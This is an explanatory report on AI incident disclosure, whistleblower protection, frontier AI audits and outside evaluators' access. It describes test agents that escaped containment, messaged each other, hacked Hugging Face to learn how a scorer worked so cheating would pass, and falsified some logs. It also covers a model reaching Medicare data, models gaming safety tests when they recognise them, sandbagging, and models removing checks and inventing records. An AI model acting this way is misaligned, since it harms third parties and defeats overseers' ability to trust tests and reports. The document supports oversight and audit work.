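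Public records of AI incidents depend heavily on the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that classifies news articles and includes AI-generated summaries. One entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), covers incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Such records are useful for spotting patterns, but they cannot include incidents that no journalist has heard about.

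### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and of the internal prototype. It had turned off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, looked for ways to cheat, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

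OpenAI's technical report, published in August, supplies most of the dates.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert during a hacking test | On-call staff trace it to the agents and advise that the test need not stop |
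| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shuts the service down | The leaders responsible for incident response do not realise that the agents' messages matter |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | The public learns of the attack, but not who was behind it |
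| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | OpenAI still does not suspect its agents |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and the two companies compare evidence | Both companies realise that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
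| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports | The public |

OpenAI announced its role quickly, within about a day of discovering it. The more serious delay came earlier, when staff saw warning signs in May and June but the people who could have stopped the tests either did not hear of the signs or did not understand them. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response". A law that required reports only after serious harm would not have helped, because on 27 June OpenAI knew of no serious harm to anyone outside the company. A useful reporting system would also have to cover near misses, at least inside the company.

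OpenAI ran the tests without the automatic review system it uses in its products. When it later applied that system to records of the attack, it found that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

The company's first public account also left a misleading impression. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. The August report shows that the alert concerned later activity in OpenAI's own systems, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The first account also left out the warnings in May and June. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, and companies shouldn't be punished for every omission, because that would discourage them from giving early notice, but somebody independent should check the account afterwards.

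### What the August reports could establish

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment apart from free access to AI models. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

METR's access to the agents' messages and reasoning allowed it to correct the public explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that they wanted to steal answers to the test, and its August report gives much the same explanation. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This affects what developers should fix, because hiding the answers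 more carefully would do little about agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

The reports also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify evidence. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but neither report settles whether they do. The answer matters for any investigation that relies on such records.

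OpenAI reported that its agents had sometimes received rewards during training for solving tasks by cheating, which encouraged them to cheat again. Other developers can check their own training for the same problem. But OpenAI's report does not include the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's account contained code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost entirely prose.

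The independent report gives the least information about the conduct of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. METR therefore could not judge why OpenAI missed the warnings in May or whether its proposed fixes would work. METR also did not check OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication. An investigator with legal powers could have asked who approved the return to testing on 7 July and what that person knew.

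METR also acknowledged that it needs good relations with developers and knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. Arnold and Llerena observed that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. In September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). His questions covered the part that METR had to leave out.

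### When the victim does not notice

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, so the public would have heard about it even if OpenAI had said nothing. The Australian government, by contrast, learned from OpenAI that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing old training incidents because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access, by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records.

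Emails and text messages also reveal delays and worries in Canberra, the Australian capital, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone about the breach. He now thinks it is better to give notice with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

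A first notice could give just the date, the affected system, what is still unknown and the name of someone to call. That would let the victim save records it would otherwise routinely delete. The government needs an office that expects these notices and knows whom to tell.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A statutory deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened the delay from August to September. It would not have helped between June and August, when OpenAI had the evidence but had not looked at it, so developers also need a duty to monitor their agents. OpenAI is now reviewing tests going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has notified over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

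### What insiders can disclose

An employee may know about a problem long before the company admits it. Someone who had seen the agents' messages in May, for example, could have warned OpenAI's leaders and, if they did nothing, a regulator. Whistleblower protection is meant to make such warnings less risky by forbidding employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish people for reporting certain concerns.

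Many whistleblower laws cover only reports of suspected lawbreaking, but it may not be illegal for a company to run a badly contained test or ignore an alarming result. An employee who reported either would be protected only if the law also covered reports of serious danger. A law may also protect employees who report to a regulator but not those who make the same report to a journalist. Reporting to a regulator is useful only if the regulator has staff who can understand the complaint and the power to investigate it.

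Companies can also protect whistleblowers through their own policies. The Future of Life Institute looks at whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and whether employees have reason to trust it. The institute found Meta's policy reasonable on paper, but said that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. It recommended that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each establish and publish a whistleblowing policy.

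A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee from revealing confidential information. Every developer needs one, or an engineer could take its trade secrets to a competitor. But an agreement that covers everything learned at work also covers evidence of danger. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism that reveals no secrets. Courts may refuse to enforce parts of these agreements, but an employee may have to pay a lawyer and risk being sued to find out which parts.

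Owning shares can make it much riskier for an employee to report a problem. AI companies often pay people partly in equity, and an employee of a private company usually cannot sell it freely. Suppose an engineer has $100,000 in savings and $3 million in shares, and her contract lets the company cancel the shares or stop her from selling them if she breaks a confidentiality agreement. A law that protects only her job leaves most of her wealth at risk. To protect her properly, the law would also have to stop the company from using her shares to punish her for a lawful report.

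Such a threat can outlast the job. Former employees no longer fear dismissal, but they may still own shares and be bound by agreements they signed, so a law about dismissal does little to help them. They may also be the people most willing to speak, although their knowledge soon goes out of date when models change every few months.

Contractors may test models or work on safeguards without counting as employees under a whistleblower law. A company can get rid of a contractor by letting the contract expire, and its reason would be hard to prove. Outside evaluators are in a similar position when they depend on a developer for future access. A law that protects people based on what they know, rather than who employs them, would cover all of these groups.

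Insiders can also be wrong, or see only part of what happened. In 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit and cited internal fears that AI "could kill us all" within the decade, according to a Common Dreams headline. Such a resignation attracts attention, but a date, a test result or the title of a document is more useful to an investigator. Even the best protection for insiders would not have guaranteed a report on 27 June, because the OpenAI staff who looked into that alert did not think it serious enough to stop the test.

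## How is a frontier AI audit carried out?

Auditors can look for problems that nobody inside the company has noticed or reported. Brundage and colleagues wrote in their January 2026 proposal that full audits of frontier developers did not yet exist. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first examples of the simplest type of audit.

### From a claim to a report

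Suppose a company claims that its safeguard against requests for help with biological weapons fails in under 0.1 per cent of attempts. Before auditors can check this claim, they have to settle which version of the model it covers, what counts as an attempt, and how much useful information an answer must contain to count as a failure.

Auditors also need criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no detailed criteria that everyone accepts, so experts will have to write some. They want auditors to record their questions, measurements and pass mark before seeing any results. This practice, which scientists call pre-registration, stops people from choosing a pass mark to fit the result.

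The auditors then decide how much of the company to examine. If they look only at the public chatbot, they may miss a version with weaker filters that the company sells to a large customer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. The audit report should list whatever the auditors left out and explain why.

OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations show how specific an audit's scope can be. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will ask whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study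 models during training.

Next, the company and the auditors sign a contract that sets out what the auditors may see and which secrets they must keep. Brundage and colleagues think that if the company withholds something without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it, as auditors in other fields do.

Auditors can learn a lot by comparing evidence from tests, documents, logs and interviews. In the example, tests may show that the filter blocks dangerous requests, and a policy may state that it is always on. Logs might then show that somebody switched it off for one customer, and perhaps only an engineer can explain who approved that. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one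 with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

Auditors should repeat some of the company's own tests and check that they are testing the same model that customers use. They need to keep their test questions secret from the company, which could otherwise train the model on them. They can add a distinctive string of text to the questions, which helps them find out later whether a model was trained on them.

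When judging the evidence, auditors should separate what they saw themselves from what the company told them. In the example, they might conclude that the filter works as claimed wherever it is on, but that the claim is false for the customer without it. They may also have to say that they cannot tell whether the claim is true.

The company then reads a draft. It can correct a wrong date or supply a record that the auditors missed, but it should not be able to bargain over the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to record the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. If the two sides still disagree, an arbitrator could decide, so that the company cannot delay the report by arguing. The company may also fix a fault before publication, but the report should describe both the fault and the fix, since a company that relies on auditors to find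 its faults may have others.

The finished report gives the audit's scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them, how much confidence they warrant and any recommended fixes. The company's board and senior executives receive the full version, and a regulator may receive it too. The public gets a summary, ideally with a statement from the auditors that it is fair. Companies will want to remove secrets before publication. OpenAI, for example, may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential details and some of the evidence, but it must not suppress a conclusion because it is unfavourable.

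### Auditing the whole company

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI, left the company in October 2024 and later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI, and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* and the proposal. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical difficulties well, but some of their employers would gain work if audits became routine.

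The proposal has eight principles. Audits should cover four kinds of risk, examine the whole company, state their level of assurance, and give auditors deep and secure access. They should also continue as systems change, employ independent experts, use rigorous methods, and produce clear reports.

The four kinds of risk are deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except incidents that did not involve frontier AI or did no great harm. They left out slower changes, such as the loss of skills across society, so that auditors would concentrate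 on harm they could link directly to a company's decisions.

A company can have one well-guarded product and still be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which auditors could examine part of a company correctly and draw the wrong conclusion about the rest:

- They might check the best-known model and overlook a riskier one. An audit of OpenAI's public products alone would have missed the internal prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.
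- The company might change a filter, a tool or an instruction after the test, so that customers use something the auditors never saw.
- Safe parts might combine into an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help if an agent breaks the task into harmless-looking steps.
- The public service might be secure while the stored weights are not. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's filters.

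Auditors look at computing hardware and governance as well as models and the software around them. They may find a model that nobody mentioned in records of how the company used its computers, or learn from interviews that staff routinely skip a check that the written policy requires.

The results of a broader audit are harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, explained that each step from a single model to a full system and then to several agents adds more factors that can alter the result. An auditor who examines the whole company will reach a more relevant conclusion than one who tests a single model, but that conclusion may be harder to quantify.

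### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to be labeled with one of four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors have more access to information and rely less on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors see | What they can detect | What they must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | The company's statements are true and its staff follow its documents |
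| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff from several departments | Careless work, selective use of test results, differences between policy and practice | The parts they sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, safety-related internal messages, and any system or decision they ask about | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Their monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
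| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections of buildings and hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption |

At level 1, auditors could test the safeguard in the example, but they would have to trust the company's claim that every customer had the same filter. At level 2, they would check that the tested version was the one on sale and rerun some of the company's own tests. At level 3, they would know when the filter changed. At level 4, they could also rule out a secret copy of the model that lacked the filter.

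A level 1 audit covers a single system for a short time, and the auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. Some other professions would not call this an audit. Brundage and colleagues still recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers, because auditors can already do it and outsiders learn more from it than from a company's own tests.

For the leading companies, the near-term goal is level 2, where auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. These companies are likely to build the most dangerous models first. As an illustration, the proposal counts a company as leading if, within the past year, it has produced a system no more than three months behind the best. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's four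 agreements provide some of the necessary access, including source code, training data and conversations with staff. But each project concerns how models behave or how OpenAI tests and monitors them, so even together they are not an audit of the whole company.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to the higher levels. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but $5 million a year would be only 0.01 per cent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue. The greater difficulty is that auditors at levels 3 and 4 must be confident that nobody has left out anything important. An employee could carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick, or disable a safeguard by changing one setting. Auditors could try to account for all the company's computing power to see whether any went into undisclosed training, but this is technically hard.

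Secrecy is another obstacle, since auditors would need to see the company's most sensitive information. Cryptographic methods let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model, but they still require too much computing power to be practical for frontier systems. In one trial of confidential testing, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used only small models that were not commercially deployed. Auditors would also need automatic alerts, since a dangerous change can take effect almost instantly.

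In January, Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They suggested that companies meanwhile try a cruder form of level 3, with carefully vetted auditors. They see level 4 as a way to check compliance with agreements between countries that would not trust each other's claims, such as the United States and China.

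The levels are described as preliminary sketches. One way to test them would be to have two teams separately audit the same company at the same level. If the teams reached different conclusions, the level would be a poor guide to how far to trust either audit.

### What a clean test proves

The claim that a safeguard fails in under 0.1 per cent of attempts looks easy to test. Suppose auditors make n independent attempts to get past it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the safeguard holds every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.001, that chance falls to 5 per cent after about 3,000 attempts.

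If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent or more, auditors who ran 3,000 trials would see no failures at most one time in 20. A clean run of 3,000 trials therefore puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1 per cent. For n clean trials, where n is large, the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 100 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
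| 30 | About 10% | 10 million |
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

The auditors can therefore support the company's claim with 3,000 clean trials, but 100 million attempts could still produce up to 100,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. Whether 100,000 failures would be tolerable depends on how much each one reveals.

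A good safeguard can also fail this test. If its true failure rate were 0.05 per cent, half the claimed limit, it would have about a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. After one failure, the auditors would need about 4,750 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. If they mistakenly marked one in five dangerous answers as harmless, they would need 3,750 trials with no recorded failure instead of 3,000.

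The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditors reword each of 30 requests 100 times, they have 3,000 trials. But if the safeguard treats every rewording of a request alike, they learn only as much as they would from 30 trials, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

It also assumes that the trials resemble later use, but attackers choose what to try. Suppose one odd phrase always gets past the filter but occurs in only one of every 100,000 ordinary attempts. A random sample of 3,000 would have about a 3 per cent chance of including it. Once someone posts the phrase online, the safeguard will fail every time for anyone who copies it, so the audited rate of 0.1 per cent will not apply to them.

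Auditors therefore also need skilled people who try to break the safeguard by any means they can think of. This search doesn't produce a failure rate, so the auditors can only report who tried, what access and tools they had, how long they spent and what they found. For a safeguard against determined attackers, this information is probably more useful than a failure rate.

### When the model recognises the test

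The calculation can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. If it identifies 90 per cent of the auditors' 3,000 trials as tests and is more careful in those, only the other 300 show how it behaves when it does not detect a test. The upper bound for ordinary use is then 1 per cent, ten times the company's claim. The auditors may not know which 300 trials those were.

Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether it looked like a real task or an assessment. They then calculated how often a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for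 guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

These scores estimate what models can do when asked, so they do not show how often a model notices a test unprompted or acts on it. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly. The real-use records came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Some differences also had nothing to do with testing. For example, all the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models.

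In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, though imperfectly, by reading the internal signals of each of the six models they studied, without relying on the models' answers. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

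A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this conflicts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when a sentence in the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The study covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice called the results very tentative.

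OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were probably in a test, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of the real cases.

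The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 23 per cent of the time, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. The real cases only roughly matched the test, so some of the gap may have other causes.

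There is also evidence that recognising a test makes little difference to how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. That was reasonable if the evaluator could not tell how much this recognition had affected the results.

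Auditors need to measure this effect for the model they are auditing. They cannot simply assume that models are a little worse than they look, because some may be better. One way to measure it is to run the same task with and without a sentence that identifies it as a test, as peralice did. This shows how sensitive the model is to the sentence, although a model that already suspects a test may not react to being told.

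Companies do not always publish measurements of how a model's awareness of being tested affects audit results. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36 per cent of those for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's internal signals linked awareness of a test to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company did little to estimate whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to adjust the rest of the results.

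Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It also worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The company now builds some tests from real internal transcripts, but it does not think realism is enough and wants other kinds of evidence too. A model can recognise even a test made from real conversations. OpenAI found that it may notice inconsistencies in the simulated replies from its tools.

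Auditors could also alter the model's internal signals so that it acts as though it were dealing with real users. Researchers have done this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, but auditors would need access to the model's inner workings to do the same. Chiodo would rather observe models when they do not detect that they are being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied in Krywko's article that sampling random real conversations does not help people anticipate new problems. Audits for the most dangerous abilities cannot wait for an example from real use, because their purpose is to find those abilities before then.

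At present, good behaviour in a test seldom justifies an auditor in writing that a model is safe in ordinary use. Auditors can report that the model behaved well under stated conditions, how often it seemed to recognise the test, and how much that changed its behaviour. Li and colleagues want testers to publish a recognition score with every safety result. If the effect of recognition is large or unknown, auditors should lower their confidence or decline to reach a conclusion.

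### How long a conclusion lasts

An audit describes a company at one point in time, but some parts of the company change much faster than others. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review governance, security and safety culture once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's responses and its filter settings.

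They also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model and the filters around it. If one of these changed significantly, the auditors would mark the conclusion as doubtful or lower its assurance level until they had reviewed it. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

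It is hard to decide which changes are significant enough to require a review. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but AI auditors have not agreed on any. Auditors would never finish if they had to review every small update, but reviewing only major releases would let a company make a model much more dangerous through a series of small updates.

Critics doubt that auditors can keep up with frontier models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from test results about a model outside the test settings. Technical standards usually take years to revise, while models change in months. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and suggest keeping an audit's goals fixed while letting its methods change.

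Continuous and event-triggered reviews are a good answer to the complaint that audit results go out of date, but a weaker answer to the same complaint about audit methods. Automatic alerts can notify auditors that a filter has changed, but rerunning an old test will not reveal a danger it was never designed to find. Tests may also need replacing with each generation of models, since OpenAI has found that a setting that seems realistic to one generation may seem artificial to the next.

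Companies hope that AI can do more of the work of finding faults in models. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to examine other models. According to Infobae, the agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records. Auditors can search far more widely this way than by hand, but somebody still has to check the agents' work. METR, for example, often found its AI assistants unreliable when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

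The auditors in the example might limit their conclusion about the safeguard to one named version of the model and its filter. The conclusion would lapse when the company retrained either one, when somebody published a new way past the filter, or after six months if neither had happened. A computer can repeat the 3,000 trials after every update, but skilled people may need weeks to search for new attacks. If the company updated the model every month, its customers would spend much of the year using a version nobody had fully checked.

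## How much access do outside evaluators need, and what do they get?

Evaluators whose work is narrower than an audit, such as testing one model for one danger, also depend on the access the company gives them. In 2026 a few evaluators worked inside leading developers for weeks at a time, but the companies still decided what the evaluators could see and whom they could talk to.

### What each kind of access can show

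Evaluators with black-box access can only send a model requests and read its answers. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and documents describing how the company built the model. Grey-box access lies in between and might reveal some of the model's internal signals as it runs. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use these definitions in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank.

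It helps to distinguish more types of access, because a company might give evaluators a model's weights but no information about its training, or let them read its internal documents but not test the model.

| Access | What evaluators can do | Questions they can answer | Questions they cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the model as a customer does | Can someone get past the safeguards today? | What could the model do without its safeguards? Does the company have a more dangerous one? |
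| Testing interface | Send many requests to chosen versions, perhaps with the safeguards off or the model's reasoning visible | What does the model know? Did the model refuse, or did a filter block it? | Could further training bring out other abilities? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own examples | Could a thief undo the safety training? | Did the company's own training reward bad behaviour? |
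| Model internals | Read and alter the weights and the signals inside the model | Does the model recognise tests? Which requests are most likely to break it? | How do the company's staff use the model? |
| Documents and staff | Read code, logs and policies, and interview people | Is the filter on for every customer? Did anyone ignore a warning? | Does the model behave as the staff believe? |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for deeper access. People can phrase a request in countless ways, so black-box testers, who can only send requests and read the answers, can easily miss the few phrasings that produce harmful ones. Evaluators who can see inside the model can calculate which changes to a request make a harmful answer more likely, and use that to guide their search. They can also test the parts of a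 product separately, including the model without its filters, which is what someone who stole the model would have.

Casper and colleagues also doubt the explanations that black-box testers can obtain, because a model's explanation of its answer may have little to do with how it produced the answer. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and the company's own test results, which help evaluators decide where to look.

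The argument for deeper access is convincing when an audit concludes that a model is safe. It is weaker when an audit finds a fault, because getting past a safeguard once through the public product proves that the safeguard can fail. Even with white-box access, researchers often cannot say what a signal inside a model means, so it may raise a suspicion without settling it.

Since 2024, evaluators have found that they need to see more, including the reasoning many models now write out before they answer. This text can reveal whether a bad action was a mistake or planned. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The institute could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so it had less evidence about GPT-5.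 OpenAI had let several other organisations read its models' reasoning directly, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

AI companies also use their own models for more of their internal work. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators cannot rule this out by testing a model shortly before release. They need to see how the company trained and monitored it.

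Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) how evaluators could check whether a model might secretly undermine its developer's safeguards. A developer should be able to show that training did not encourage this, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that someone would notice if the model reasoned about doing it. Evaluators can run tests through a good interface, but they need training records to learn what the training encouraged and logs of the model's actions to check internal use.

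### Why developers hold back

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, discovery of ways past its safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work has ended. They rate each risk for six types of access, from sending requests to using the company's computing infrastructure. The ratings are rough. They are based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project.

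Outside evaluators have already had security problems. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, according to METR's *Updates*, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. ITPro reported that misconfigurations by Irregular, an outside testing firm, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies also worry that trade secrets will reach competitors through evaluators, which is a reasonable fear when the same few organisations test several rivals. Evaluators may also produce hazardous findings, such as a working method of bypassing a safeguard.

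In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, says outside evaluators can confirm a company's work, test its claims with their own methods, or supply expertise it lacks. To repeat a company's test exactly, they need an almost identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The forum concedes that this is often difficult, and sometimes impossible if the test depends on trade secrets or on infrastructure the company cannot safely share.

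Outsiders can instead review the method. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what an attacker could do with them. Few outside organisations had the resources to repeat this work, so OpenAI sent its methods and results to outside reviewers. It changed the experiment in response to their comments and explained why it rejected some of their advice. This is a sensible use of limited access, but the forum points out that such a review cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

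Other precautions let evaluators see more without taking it away:

- **On-site rooms.** Evaluators work in the company's building on the company's computers. This makes copying harder, but the company may be able to watch what they look at, and staff may speak less freely if a visitor has an escort.
- **Secure remote access.** The model stays on the company's machines, and evaluators send it requests or programs. Casper and colleagues suggested that evaluators could study a model's internals in this way without downloading its weights. The company can record what they do and end their access on a set date. Evaluators need protection too, so OpenAI has sometimes agreed not to retain their data.
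- **Staged disclosure.** The company sees the findings first and has time to fix any faults before publication. OpenAI included this in the principles it set out for assessors in September, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. It should come with a deadline, or a company could postpone publication by never finishing the repairs.

Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access their task requires, and only for as long as they need it. This is standard practice in computer security, but it suits a narrow test better than an open-ended investigation, because evaluators looking for a problem nobody has thought of cannot say beforehand which files they will need.

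### Three weeks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has an automated system that watches for misbehaviour by the AI agents its staff use. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tried to find its weaknesses. They started on the day OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack.

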